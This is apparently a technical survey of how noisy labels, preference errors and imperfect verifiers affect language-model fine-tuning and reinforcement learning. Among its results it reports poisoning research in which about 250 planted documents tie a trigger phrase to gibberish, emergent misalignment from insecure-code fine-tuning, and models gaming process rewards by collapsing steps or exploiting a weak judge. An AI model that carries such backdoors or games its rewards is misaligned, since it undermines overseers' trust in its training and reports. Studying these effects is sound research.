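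Later work limited the claim. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning kept improving with more fine-tuning examples. A thousand examples may be enough to set a model's tone but too few for it to do as well as it could on harder tasks.

Small sets nonetheless worked for reasoning once the underlying models had improved. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues selected 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000, each with a worked solution written by another model. After fine-tuning on these, a model with 32 billion weights solved 15 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 16 after training on the whole pool and 11 after training on 1,000 random problems. With only 30 test problems, the one-problem difference is meaningless, and the four-problem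 difference is only weak evidence that careful selection helped.

When Muennighoff and colleagues had a model grade the solutions in the chosen set, it judged only a little over half to be correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers an explanation for why such data can still help. Many of the steps in a solution with a wrong final answer are sound, and a model can learn from those. A solution that goes wrong at its last step would count as 100% wrong by its answer and perhaps 10% wrong by its steps. A set of worked solutions may therefore contain much more correct instruction than the share of wrong answers suggests.

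### More labels or better labels

Someone with a fixed budget often has to choose between many cheap labels and a few good ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, where they priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. The dollar is a made-up unit, since a reliable label for the problems they have in mind, such as finding subtle security flaws in software, would cost far more.

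The tasks were standard language tests turned into yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score 50%. Mallen and Belrose produced weak labels by training a small model, with half a billion weights, on 8,000 correctly labelled examples and having it label new ones. They then trained Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, first on the weak labels and then on the good ones, ending each stage when performance on held-out examples stopped improving. The held-out examples counted towards the budget.

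Averaged over five datasets, the best way to spend the money changed with the budget:

- Up to $64, weak labels alone worked best. The budget could not buy enough labels of either kind to finish training the model, and ten weak labels moved it further in the right direction than one good label.
- At $256 to $512, a mixture worked best. Weak labels took the model most of the way, after which each further dollar did more good when spent on correct labels.
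- From $1,024, good labels alone worked best, because there were enough of them to train the model fully.

Mallen and Belrose also tried variants of this procedure on three of the datasets. One placed two labelled examples in every prompt during fine-tuning. Another used the good labels on the cases the model was least certain about after the weak stage. A third added a term to the training objective that rewards confident answers. For comparison, they tested prompts with labelled examples but no fine-tuning. The table gives the best accuracy for each budget, with the share of weak labels that the basic method used to reach it.

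| Budget | Weak, then good | Share of weak labels | Two examples in each prompt | Good labels for uncertain cases | Confidence term | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | – | – | – | – | – | 58% |
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 63% | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 75% | 70% | 69% | 58% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 77% | 79% | 76% | 58% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% | 82% | 82% | 58% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 58% |

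Repeated runs typically differed by one to three points, so many of the gaps between methods are too small to matter. The clearest gain is the five points from adding two examples to the prompt with a $65 budget. At $1,025, the best mix on these three datasets still included 30% weak labels, but each cost a tenth as much as a good label, so together they used only about 4% of the money. At $257, the best mix split the money almost evenly between roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones.

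Mallen and Belrose found that weak labels lost their advantage as the budget grew. Under the inverse-square law for random errors, a label with a 30% chance of being wrong is worth about 16% of a correct one, so at 10% of the price it would be the better buy at every budget. The weak labels probably lost their advantage because the small model's errors were systematic, so more of its labels brought more of the same mistakes. The stronger model can somewhat outperform the weak model that trained it (weak-to-strong generalization), but it did better with correct labels.

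The price of weak labels also matters. When Mallen and Belrose raised it to $0.50 per label, the basic method's accuracy with a $65 budget fell from 70% to 56%, and with a $1,025 budget the best plan was to buy only good labels.

Mallen and Belrose combined fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. The quality of the fine-tuning labels made a substantial difference, but it made little difference whether the prompt examples had weak or good labels, as Min and colleagues would have predicted.

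Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but the same numbers brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-weight version. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, reached 92% accuracy with about ten good examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose never found a budget at which it needed weak labels. OpenAI's own training of that model may explain part of this result. Still, the trend suggests that as models improve, buying a few good labels becomes better than buying many poor ones, provided that the model already has the relevant knowledge.

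Later experiments support parts of this picture, though they do not repeat the budget comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on about 1,200 mathematics problems, with some of the answers in the key randomly replaced by wrong ones. The model already had most of the skill before this training. It still did well when 60% of the answers were wrong. With 90% wrong, about 120 correct answers remained among roughly 1,100 wrong ones, and the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct answer.

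*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) supports the contrast between prompts and fine-tuning. Its task was to decide whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, with the "yes" and "no" labels reversed. Prompting alone did very poorly, and fine-tuning did significantly better. Training makes a model follow its labels more closely, whether they are right or wrong. The claim that label quality hardly matters in prompts has weaker support. Mallen and Belrose tested familiar kinds of question, which they warned favour prompting, and Jiao and colleagues show that one wrong label can badly hurt performance when the task is new to the model.

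All the tasks in Mallen and Belrose's study had two possible answers, and none could measure accuracy above 99%. Mallen and Belrose could not tell whether good labels matter more above that level, because they might settle rare and difficult cases, or less, because the model already represents the task clearly.

### When a few patterned errors matter in a large dataset

A small group of errors can affect what a model learns even when the dataset is very large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on text that included planted documents linking a particular phrase to gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, whatever the model's size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times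 as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

The clean text did not counteract the planted documents because almost none of it contained the phrase. The effect of bad examples depends on how many clean examples cover the same situation. For a rare situation, that number can stay near zero however large the dataset grows, so accidental errors that annotators share can persist there too. Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour in fairly small models, and more complex behaviours or much larger models may need more documents.

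Fine-tuning on wrong answers can also change how a model responds on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose responses contained security flaws and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, even though the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something general about how to treat users, as well as about code.

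All the examples in these experiments followed the harmful pattern. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect advice in several subjects and found that the share of incorrect data needed to produce broad misbehaviour ranged from a quarter to three-quarters, depending on the subject. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on programming, finance, health and law. With 10% to 25% wrong data, the model's performance within the subject dropped sharply, but its broader conduct held up.

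The share of wrong data matters here, whereas the planted documents worked at almost any share. A correct medical answer is evidence that the model should not give bad medical advice, so correct examples directly counteract the wrong ones. They can also undo the damage afterwards. OpenAI's researchers restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples. Ordinary labelling error rates of a few per cent are well below the thresholds in these studies, but a small fine-tuning set from one careless or dishonest source could easily exceed them.

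## What comparisons, scores, step-by-step marks and written comments convey

A correct answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A judge who is sometimes wrong conveys less. If the judge is right with probability p, each judgment conveys on average

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Judge's accuracy | Bits per judgment |
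|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

One judgment at 99% accuracy therefore conveys about as much information as eight at 70%. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% doubles the judge's advantage over guessing and quadruples the information. This is another form of the inverse-square law for random errors.

Detail can make up for inaccuracy. Suppose that a solution has ten steps, each as likely to be sound as faulty. Marking every step with 90% accuracy conveys 5.3 bits, while a single verdict on the whole solution cannot convey more than one bit, however accurate it is. But if 95% of steps are sound, even a perfect mark on a step conveys only 0.29 bits on average, because the learner could usually have guessed it. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the same misunderstanding affects all ten marks, they convey much less than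 ten times the information in one.

### How random flips shrink a preference

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change the predicted preference. Comparisons therefore show which response is better, but not whether either is good. A single comparison also doesn't show how much better the winner is. The reward model has to learn that from how often people choose one kind of response over another.

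Suppose response A truly leads response B by two points, so that raters choose A 88% of the time. If 20% of the recorded choices then flip at random, A's share becomes

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73

The formula converts 73% into a lead of only one point. With 40% of choices flipped, A's share is 58% and its lead is 0.3 points. Flipped choices shrink large leads the most. With a 20% flip rate, A's share can't exceed 80%, a lead of 1.4 points, even if every rater truly prefers A.

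Even when some comparisons are mislabelled, the better response still scores higher. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly for training to improve on the starting model. Their proof assumes unlimited data and error rates that are below one half and do not depend on the responses, but they note that real annotators probably make more mistakes when two responses are similar. Correct ranking does not guarantee the best possible result. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, so smaller score differences produce smaller improvements.

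### Training on noisy comparisons

Most experiments on preference noise use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO gives each response the score

β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

and puts the difference between two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. If β is 0.5 and training has made A four times as likely as before and B half as likely, A leads by 0.5 × ln 8, or about one point. The formula then predicts that a rater will prefer A 74% of the time. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

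Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected earlier estimates that 20% to 40% of the comparisons used in training are wrong. "Wrong" here means differing from a reference judgment, such as an expert's, so the estimates include some reasonable disagreement. To control the error rate, they treated the scores of a model with 11 billion weights as the truth and corrupted its choices. They then trained a model with 770 million weights to summarise Reddit posts or hold a conversation, and counted how often its responses beat those of the starting model.

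When fewer than 30% of comparisons were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of wrong comparisons lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of comparisons were wrong, but made the model worse at 50%. Random errors did about as much harm as errors concentrated on close pairs. None of the simulated errors consistently favoured a recognisable kind of response, such as longer responses, so the experiment does not show that errors of that kind would do as little harm at low rates.

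Gao and colleagues also tried training only on pairs with a clear winner. This removed over half the data but still helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It did not help when labels were flipped uniformly at random. Their filter identified clear pairs using the true scores, which real developers do not have.

Several versions of DPO try to allow for noise. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each recorded choice as probably, but not certainly, right. Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects the loss for noise using a known error rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that when a share ε of comparisons flips at random, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as it would without noise, which matches the inverse-square law.

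Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on writing positive film reviews, using only pairs with a clear difference and flipping 40% of the choices. On a scale where 1 is best, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean data. But rDPO did not keep this advantage in broader tests by Nishimori and colleagues, who fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 20,000 comparisons from each of two general datasets and gave rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses.

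| Method | Anthropic HH, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss is "symmetric", which means that the penalties for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant K. If ℓ is the penalty for the true label, random flips make the average penalty

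(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(K − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ + εK

Flips therefore shrink the differences between candidate models without changing their order, as they do for simple counts of disagreements. DPO's usual loss lacks this property. When a model prefers A by five points and the label favours B, DPO's penalty is 5.0 and keeps growing as the model becomes more confident. The sigmoid penalty is 0.99 and cannot exceed 1, so the label has very little further influence. But a correct label has just as little influence on a model that is confidently wrong.

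The usual loss did much worse in Nishimori and colleagues' other experiment, in which a network learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the usual loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. The digit network went through its data 100 times and the language model only once, so memorising wrong labels may explain part of the difference between the experiments, although the tasks and models also differed.

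Another approach is to identify individual errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every comparison a weight between 1 (use the label as given) and 0 (reverse it). The weight stays at 1 when the model ranks the two responses the same way as the label, and falls when the model strongly favors the opposite ranking. In the paper's tests with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the win rate did not fall as flips increased, and it exceeded that of ordinary DPO on clean labels. Undoing the added flips could at best match clean labels, so some of the gain probably has another cause, such as errors already in the data.

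Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on every such method. If a true choice and a flipped one are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knew the true scores would misclassify a single choice with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the difference between the scores. This probability is 12% for a two-point difference and 38% for half a point, so one annotation is not enough to identify errors reliably on close pairs.

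Trusting the model's own judgment can also conceal systematic errors. If most raters mistake length for quality, the model will learn to prefer length and agree with the mistaken labels. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator is likely to judge the material. The resulting preference models gave more weight to features such as factual accuracy. The adjustment requires developers to know something about what their annotators can judge.

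### When both demonstrations and comparisons are unreliable

Language models usually learn from demonstrations, which are complete responses to imitate, before they learn from comparisons. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested training in which both are unreliable. They used small language models with 2 or 7 billion weights to supervise models with 7 or 70 billion on school mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions. Each supervisor learned from correct answers to half of the training problems, then wrote demonstrations for the other half. A second version of each supervisor learned to choose between two responses.

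After fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations, the larger model in all four pairings outperformed the small model that had written them, but it remained well below the level it reached with correct demonstrations. DPO on the small model's comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance. Comparisons from a perfect judge did improve the same fine-tuned model, so the flawed demonstrations had not ruled out further progress.

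Ye and colleagues traced the problem to β, which limits how much the model can change during training. With perfect comparisons, a small β worked best because it allowed large changes. With unreliable comparisons, a small β let the model learn the judge's mistakes, while a large β kept it from correcting what it had learned from bad demonstrations.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations and then trains a new model on them. Each round has five steps:

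1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new responses to the problems in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat mistakes it has memorised.
4. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the total per round and starting with the judge's most confident choices.

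Training then restarts from the original pretrained model, using the revised demonstrations. Suppose that only one of the two responses is correct for each of 200 problems, and that the new response is the correct one for 100 of them. A judge who is right 60% of the time will accept 60 corrections and 40 new errors, a net gain of 20 correct demonstrations. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without consulting the judge, performance fell, so even this weak feedback was useful.

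The table shows accuracy on school mathematics, including results for IPO, a variant of DPO that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

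These DPO results come from filtered data. Ye and colleagues trained on the 15% of comparisons about which the judge was most confident. Training on all the comparisons gave only 32% after one round.

The corrections for random noise did not solve the problem, and Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the small model's errors were systematic. The mathematics of rDPO supports their explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO gives every label more influence than DPO does. Random errors still cancel out on average, but errors with a consistent pattern do not. This may also be why Gao and colleagues found DPO useful at much higher noise rates. The wrong choices in their data followed no pattern that a model could learn, and their starting models had learned from human-written summaries or from responses that raters had preferred, not from a weaker model's flawed demonstrations.

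Ye and colleagues then tested a 70-billion-parameter model with human supervisors. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method "random forest", described an unmapped forest. A judge replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. ILR again did better than DPO over two rounds, but DPO did improve the model here. With a small β, the model improved quickly and then levelled off. Ye and colleagues think the workers' comparisons were fairly reliable, since people could judge these responses even in a hurry. The evidence that DPO adds nothing therefore comes from the earlier tests with simulated supervisors. Ye and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

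### Marking each step

An outcome reward judges only the final answer, so it doesn't show a model where its reasoning went wrong. A process reward marks each step. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 used step-by-step labels for mathematics to train process reward models, which learn to give these marks. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), they found these models more reliable than reward models trained only on outcomes. Lightman and colleagues used human labels, and *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes the cost of collecting them as the main obstacle.

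Later researchers automated the marks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's mark is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight after step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. This method needs only an answer key, but it introduces new errors. The model may recover from a faulty step or fail after a sound one, so the mark partly measures the model's own ability. The mark also varies by chance. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, it is typically off by about 18 percentage points. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* cites a 2025 comparison in which asking a language model to judge the steps produced better training data than this method did.

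Process rewards can also lead a model to leave tasks unfinished. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos, with extra rewards for good intermediate steps such as inspecting the footage. When these rewards had a fixed weight, the model scored lower than with outcome rewards alone on all but one type of task. The share of attempts cut off before completion rose from 0.3% to 44.1%. Phasing out the process rewards early in training removed most of the harm. The average score on three task types was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, and the model improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050 on the fourth type.

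Some models learn to give the judge fewer steps to mark. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model that received only process rewards eventually wrote a single step and stopped. In another run, it put its whole solution into one long step. One step gives the judge only one opportunity to find a fault, which is probably why the model was rewarded for doing this.

By 2026, researchers were therefore mostly combining step marks with a check on the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes answer checks as reliable but sparse in information, while step marks give more information but come from a learned model that may be biased. Posterior GRPO, a method for programming, rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. PRIME works out step rewards from labels on final answers alone. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with automatic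 checks, such as whether each operation in a program receives and returns the right type of data. These checks are exact, but a step can have the right type and still be a bad idea.

A model can also learn to check solutions step by step without step marks. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to judge whether solutions were correct and rewarded it only for the right final verdict. The model's written reasoning got better at finding faulty steps, because checking the steps helped it reach the right verdict. When reliable verdicts are plentiful, a model can therefore produce some of the step-level detail itself.

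### Scores for parts, rubrics, comments and token-by-token teaching

Open-ended responses have no steps to mark, but an annotator can score each passage separately for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. This lets training reward a good paragraph in an otherwise poor response, which a single comparison cannot do. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) points out that it also allows more errors, because the annotator may get any of the scores wrong as well as misjudge which response is better overall. Most noise corrections are too coarse to handle errors in individual scores. *PORT* (2026) notes that they usually give a whole pair of responses one weight, even though some parts may be more informative than others.

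A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Suppose response A truly meets eight of ten criteria, response B meets five, and the grader gets each criterion wrong 10% of the time at random. The totals put B ahead about 2% of the time and tie about 6% of the time, so comparing totals is more accurate than relying on any single mark. But a grader who is impressed by a confident tone may make the same mistake on several criteria, and those errors don't cancel. A rubric also omits whatever its author did not think of. A single rubric used for every topic misses more of what matters to a particular question, which is one reason to write a separate rubric for each question, as Lv and colleagues did for research reports.

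Written comments can convey more than any fixed set of marks. "The minus sign in step 4 should be a plus" identifies the faulty step and supplies the correction. Comments can also reveal errors that a rating missed. In 2024 work cited by Ye and colleagues, models that write critiques found flaws in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. But a comment has no numerical value that training can use directly. The model can instead revise its response and learn from the revision, but then both the comment and the revision can be wrong. A critic can also invent a fault, and a specific, well-written complaint about a correct step may be more persuasive than a cross wrongly placed beside it.

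The most detailed feedback comes from another model. In distillation, a stronger model gives its probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. A 500-token response provides 500 sets of probabilities instead of one judgment of the whole response. The student learns which token was best and which alternatives were nearly as good. It also learns the teacher's mistakes, and nothing in the method corrects them.

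*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* uses a second model's probabilities to reward individual tokens, so it needs no human labels. The second model comes from a different family because a model can exploit another family's biases less easily than its own. But the second model's probabilities are useful only where they are better than those of the model being trained. No suitable second model exists for a task at which the model being trained already outperforms every other model and person.

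## Reward errors that slow or weaken reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, every wrong label pulls the model towards a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a verifier's mistake matters only if it changes the reward for an answer the model gives. The model can learn to trigger some mistakes to earn undeserved rewards, which can ruin training. Mistakes it can't exploit usually slow training and sometimes also reduce accuracy.

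### One round of training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the common method of training with a verifier, compares each answer's mark with the average of its group and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, four right and four wrong. With a perfect verifier the average mark is 0.5, so the right answers are 0.5 above the average and the wrong ones 0.5 below.

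Now suppose that the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. Right answers get 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, for a group average of 0.55. The right answers are now only 0.35 above the average and the wrong ones 0.35 below, so the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. That gap is Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that ignores correctness has a J of 0. False positives also raise every answer's expected mark, but subtracting the group average removes that increase and leaves only the gap between correct and incorrect answers. If both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor as in the inverse-square law for random label errors.

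A single round can still reinforce a wrong answer. If all eight answers are wrong, a perfect verifier scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing. A verifier with a 10% false-positive rate has a 57% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. But random errors favour different wrong answers each time, so their effects mostly cancel over many rounds.

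### The sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the average effect of many such rounds on p, the share of a model's answers to a problem that are wrong. In the simplest version of their model,

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update (in earlier formulas η was an error rate), and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training:

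- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If J is below zero, the share rises towards 100%.

Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, so even a weak tendency adds up. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. The equation also implies that a model learns fastest from problems it gets right about half the time. If it never gets a problem right, training has no correct answer to reinforce, however good the verifier is.

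Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests (short programs that check whether code gives the right output) on each answer, then randomly flipped some of the results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
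|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The other results also went in the predicted directions. Every run stopped after two passes through the data, so the experiment can't show that the noisier runs would eventually have caught up.

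The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 gave different results. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict the opposite of what happened, that false negatives should do more harm. The full equation fits the results better. For a problem the model gets right 12.8% of the time, it predicts training more than twice as fast with the verifier that makes only false negatives. If one of eight answers is right, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer can reward only that one, but a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers will also reward about five wrong ones, so the right answer hardly stands out.

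### Why the last errors take so long to remove

The balance changes as the model improves. With a perfect verifier, almost every mark becomes a 1, so the standard deviation approaches zero, and dividing by it magnifies the difference between right answers and the rare wrong one. False negatives give some right answers a 0, which keeps the standard deviation from falling below a floor of σ₀ = √(b(1 − b)), where b is the false-negative rate.

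Rad and colleagues derive two formulas for the share of wrong answers late in training, after time t:

- with a perfect verifier, p ≈ 4/(η²t²)
- with some false negatives, p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt)

Take a verifier with 10% false negatives and no false positives, which gives a J of 0.9 and a σ₀ of 0.3. These rates are realistic. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a rule-based checker that wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard mathematics test and accepted no wrong ones. Solving the formulas for t gives:

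| Wrong answers remaining | Time with a perfect verifier | Time with 10% false negatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20/η | 33/η | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 63/η | 333/η | 5.3 |

These figures are calculated from an idealised model, not measured. Solving the full equation, starting from 50% wrong answers, gives slightly larger ratios of 2.1 and 5.5. In either case, the delay grows as the target becomes stricter. Reducing the remaining errors a hundredfold makes the ratio about ten times as large.

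Random false positives matter much less at this stage, because few wrong answers are left to accept. With 10% false positives and no false negatives, the corresponding formula gives a delay of only about 5%. All these calculations assume constant error rates, although a verifier may become less accurate as the model's answers change. They also treat each problem separately, although training on one problem usually helps with others.

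### Experiments with random flips

Language models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. A model with 7 billion weights still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. It didn't learn when 50% were flipped, which makes J zero. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

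Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Their score is essentially the share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In one set of experiments, they sometimes reversed every test result for every answer to a problem. An 8-billion-parameter model finished within one point of its score without reversals when this happened up to 20% of the time, two points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain.

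At the same error rate, errors that affected single answers did more harm. The table shows the best score each model reached when 10% of results were flipped in different ways.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean results) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all answers to a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
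| A single result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing all the rewards in 10% of groups flips the sign of every advantage in those groups but leaves the other 90% intact. When each answer has its own 10% chance of error, only 43% of groups of eight contain no errors. In the rest, a wrong answer can rank above a right one, and dividing by a standard deviation that includes the errors distorts the advantages further. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

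Real errors probably fall between these extremes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may account for part of that correlation.

The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper is broader than their experiments support. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up, whereas a faulty test makes the same mistake every time. They also kept a small penalty for failing to present code in the required format, so models could improve by learning the format even when the test results were uninformative. When they replaced the tests with language-model judges, training with a 30-billion-weight judge reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-weight judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while that judge's marks kept rising. This suggests an exploitable error, although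 Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each judge and did not identify the cause.

### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

In theory, a model trained with a noisy verifier can catch up if it trains for longer. But developers usually train for a fixed number of steps, so the delay lowers the model's final accuracy. In the example with 10% false negatives, the model still gets about 0.5% of answers wrong at the point when a model trained with a perfect verifier would get 0.1% wrong.

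Longer training isn't always possible either. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the score of a Llama model trained with error-free test results peaked at 0.658 early in training, then fell to 0.505. A noisy verifier that slowed such a model's learning might leave it too little time to improve before its score began to fall.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the harm from verifier errors permanent. Training settles where the penalty balances the push from the rewards. A noisy verifier weakens that push, so training settles closer to the starting model. Suppose the starting model is wrong half the time, the penalty has one-tenth the weight of the learning rate, and the other constant in Rad and colleagues' equation is 1. The share of wrong answers then settles at about 7% with a perfect verifier and about 10.5% with 10% false negatives, and further training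 does not remove the difference. When J is negative, however, the penalty helps by preventing the model from collapsing completely.

Some experiments with reward errors have recorded lower final scores. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025), depending on the model. Those runs used a fixed training length and a penalty. They also left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability, and restoring it recovered about six points. In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the errors came from a rule-based checker that rejected some correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 51.8 with those errors and 54.5 after another model corrected them.

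### Wrong answers in the answer key

If the answer key has a misprint for a question, the verifier always rejects the right answer, so the false-negative rate for that question is 100%. The verifier also accepts the misprinted wrong answer. J is therefore zero if the model never gives that wrong answer and negative if it sometimes does. The model can learn to answer the question correctly only by learning from other questions.

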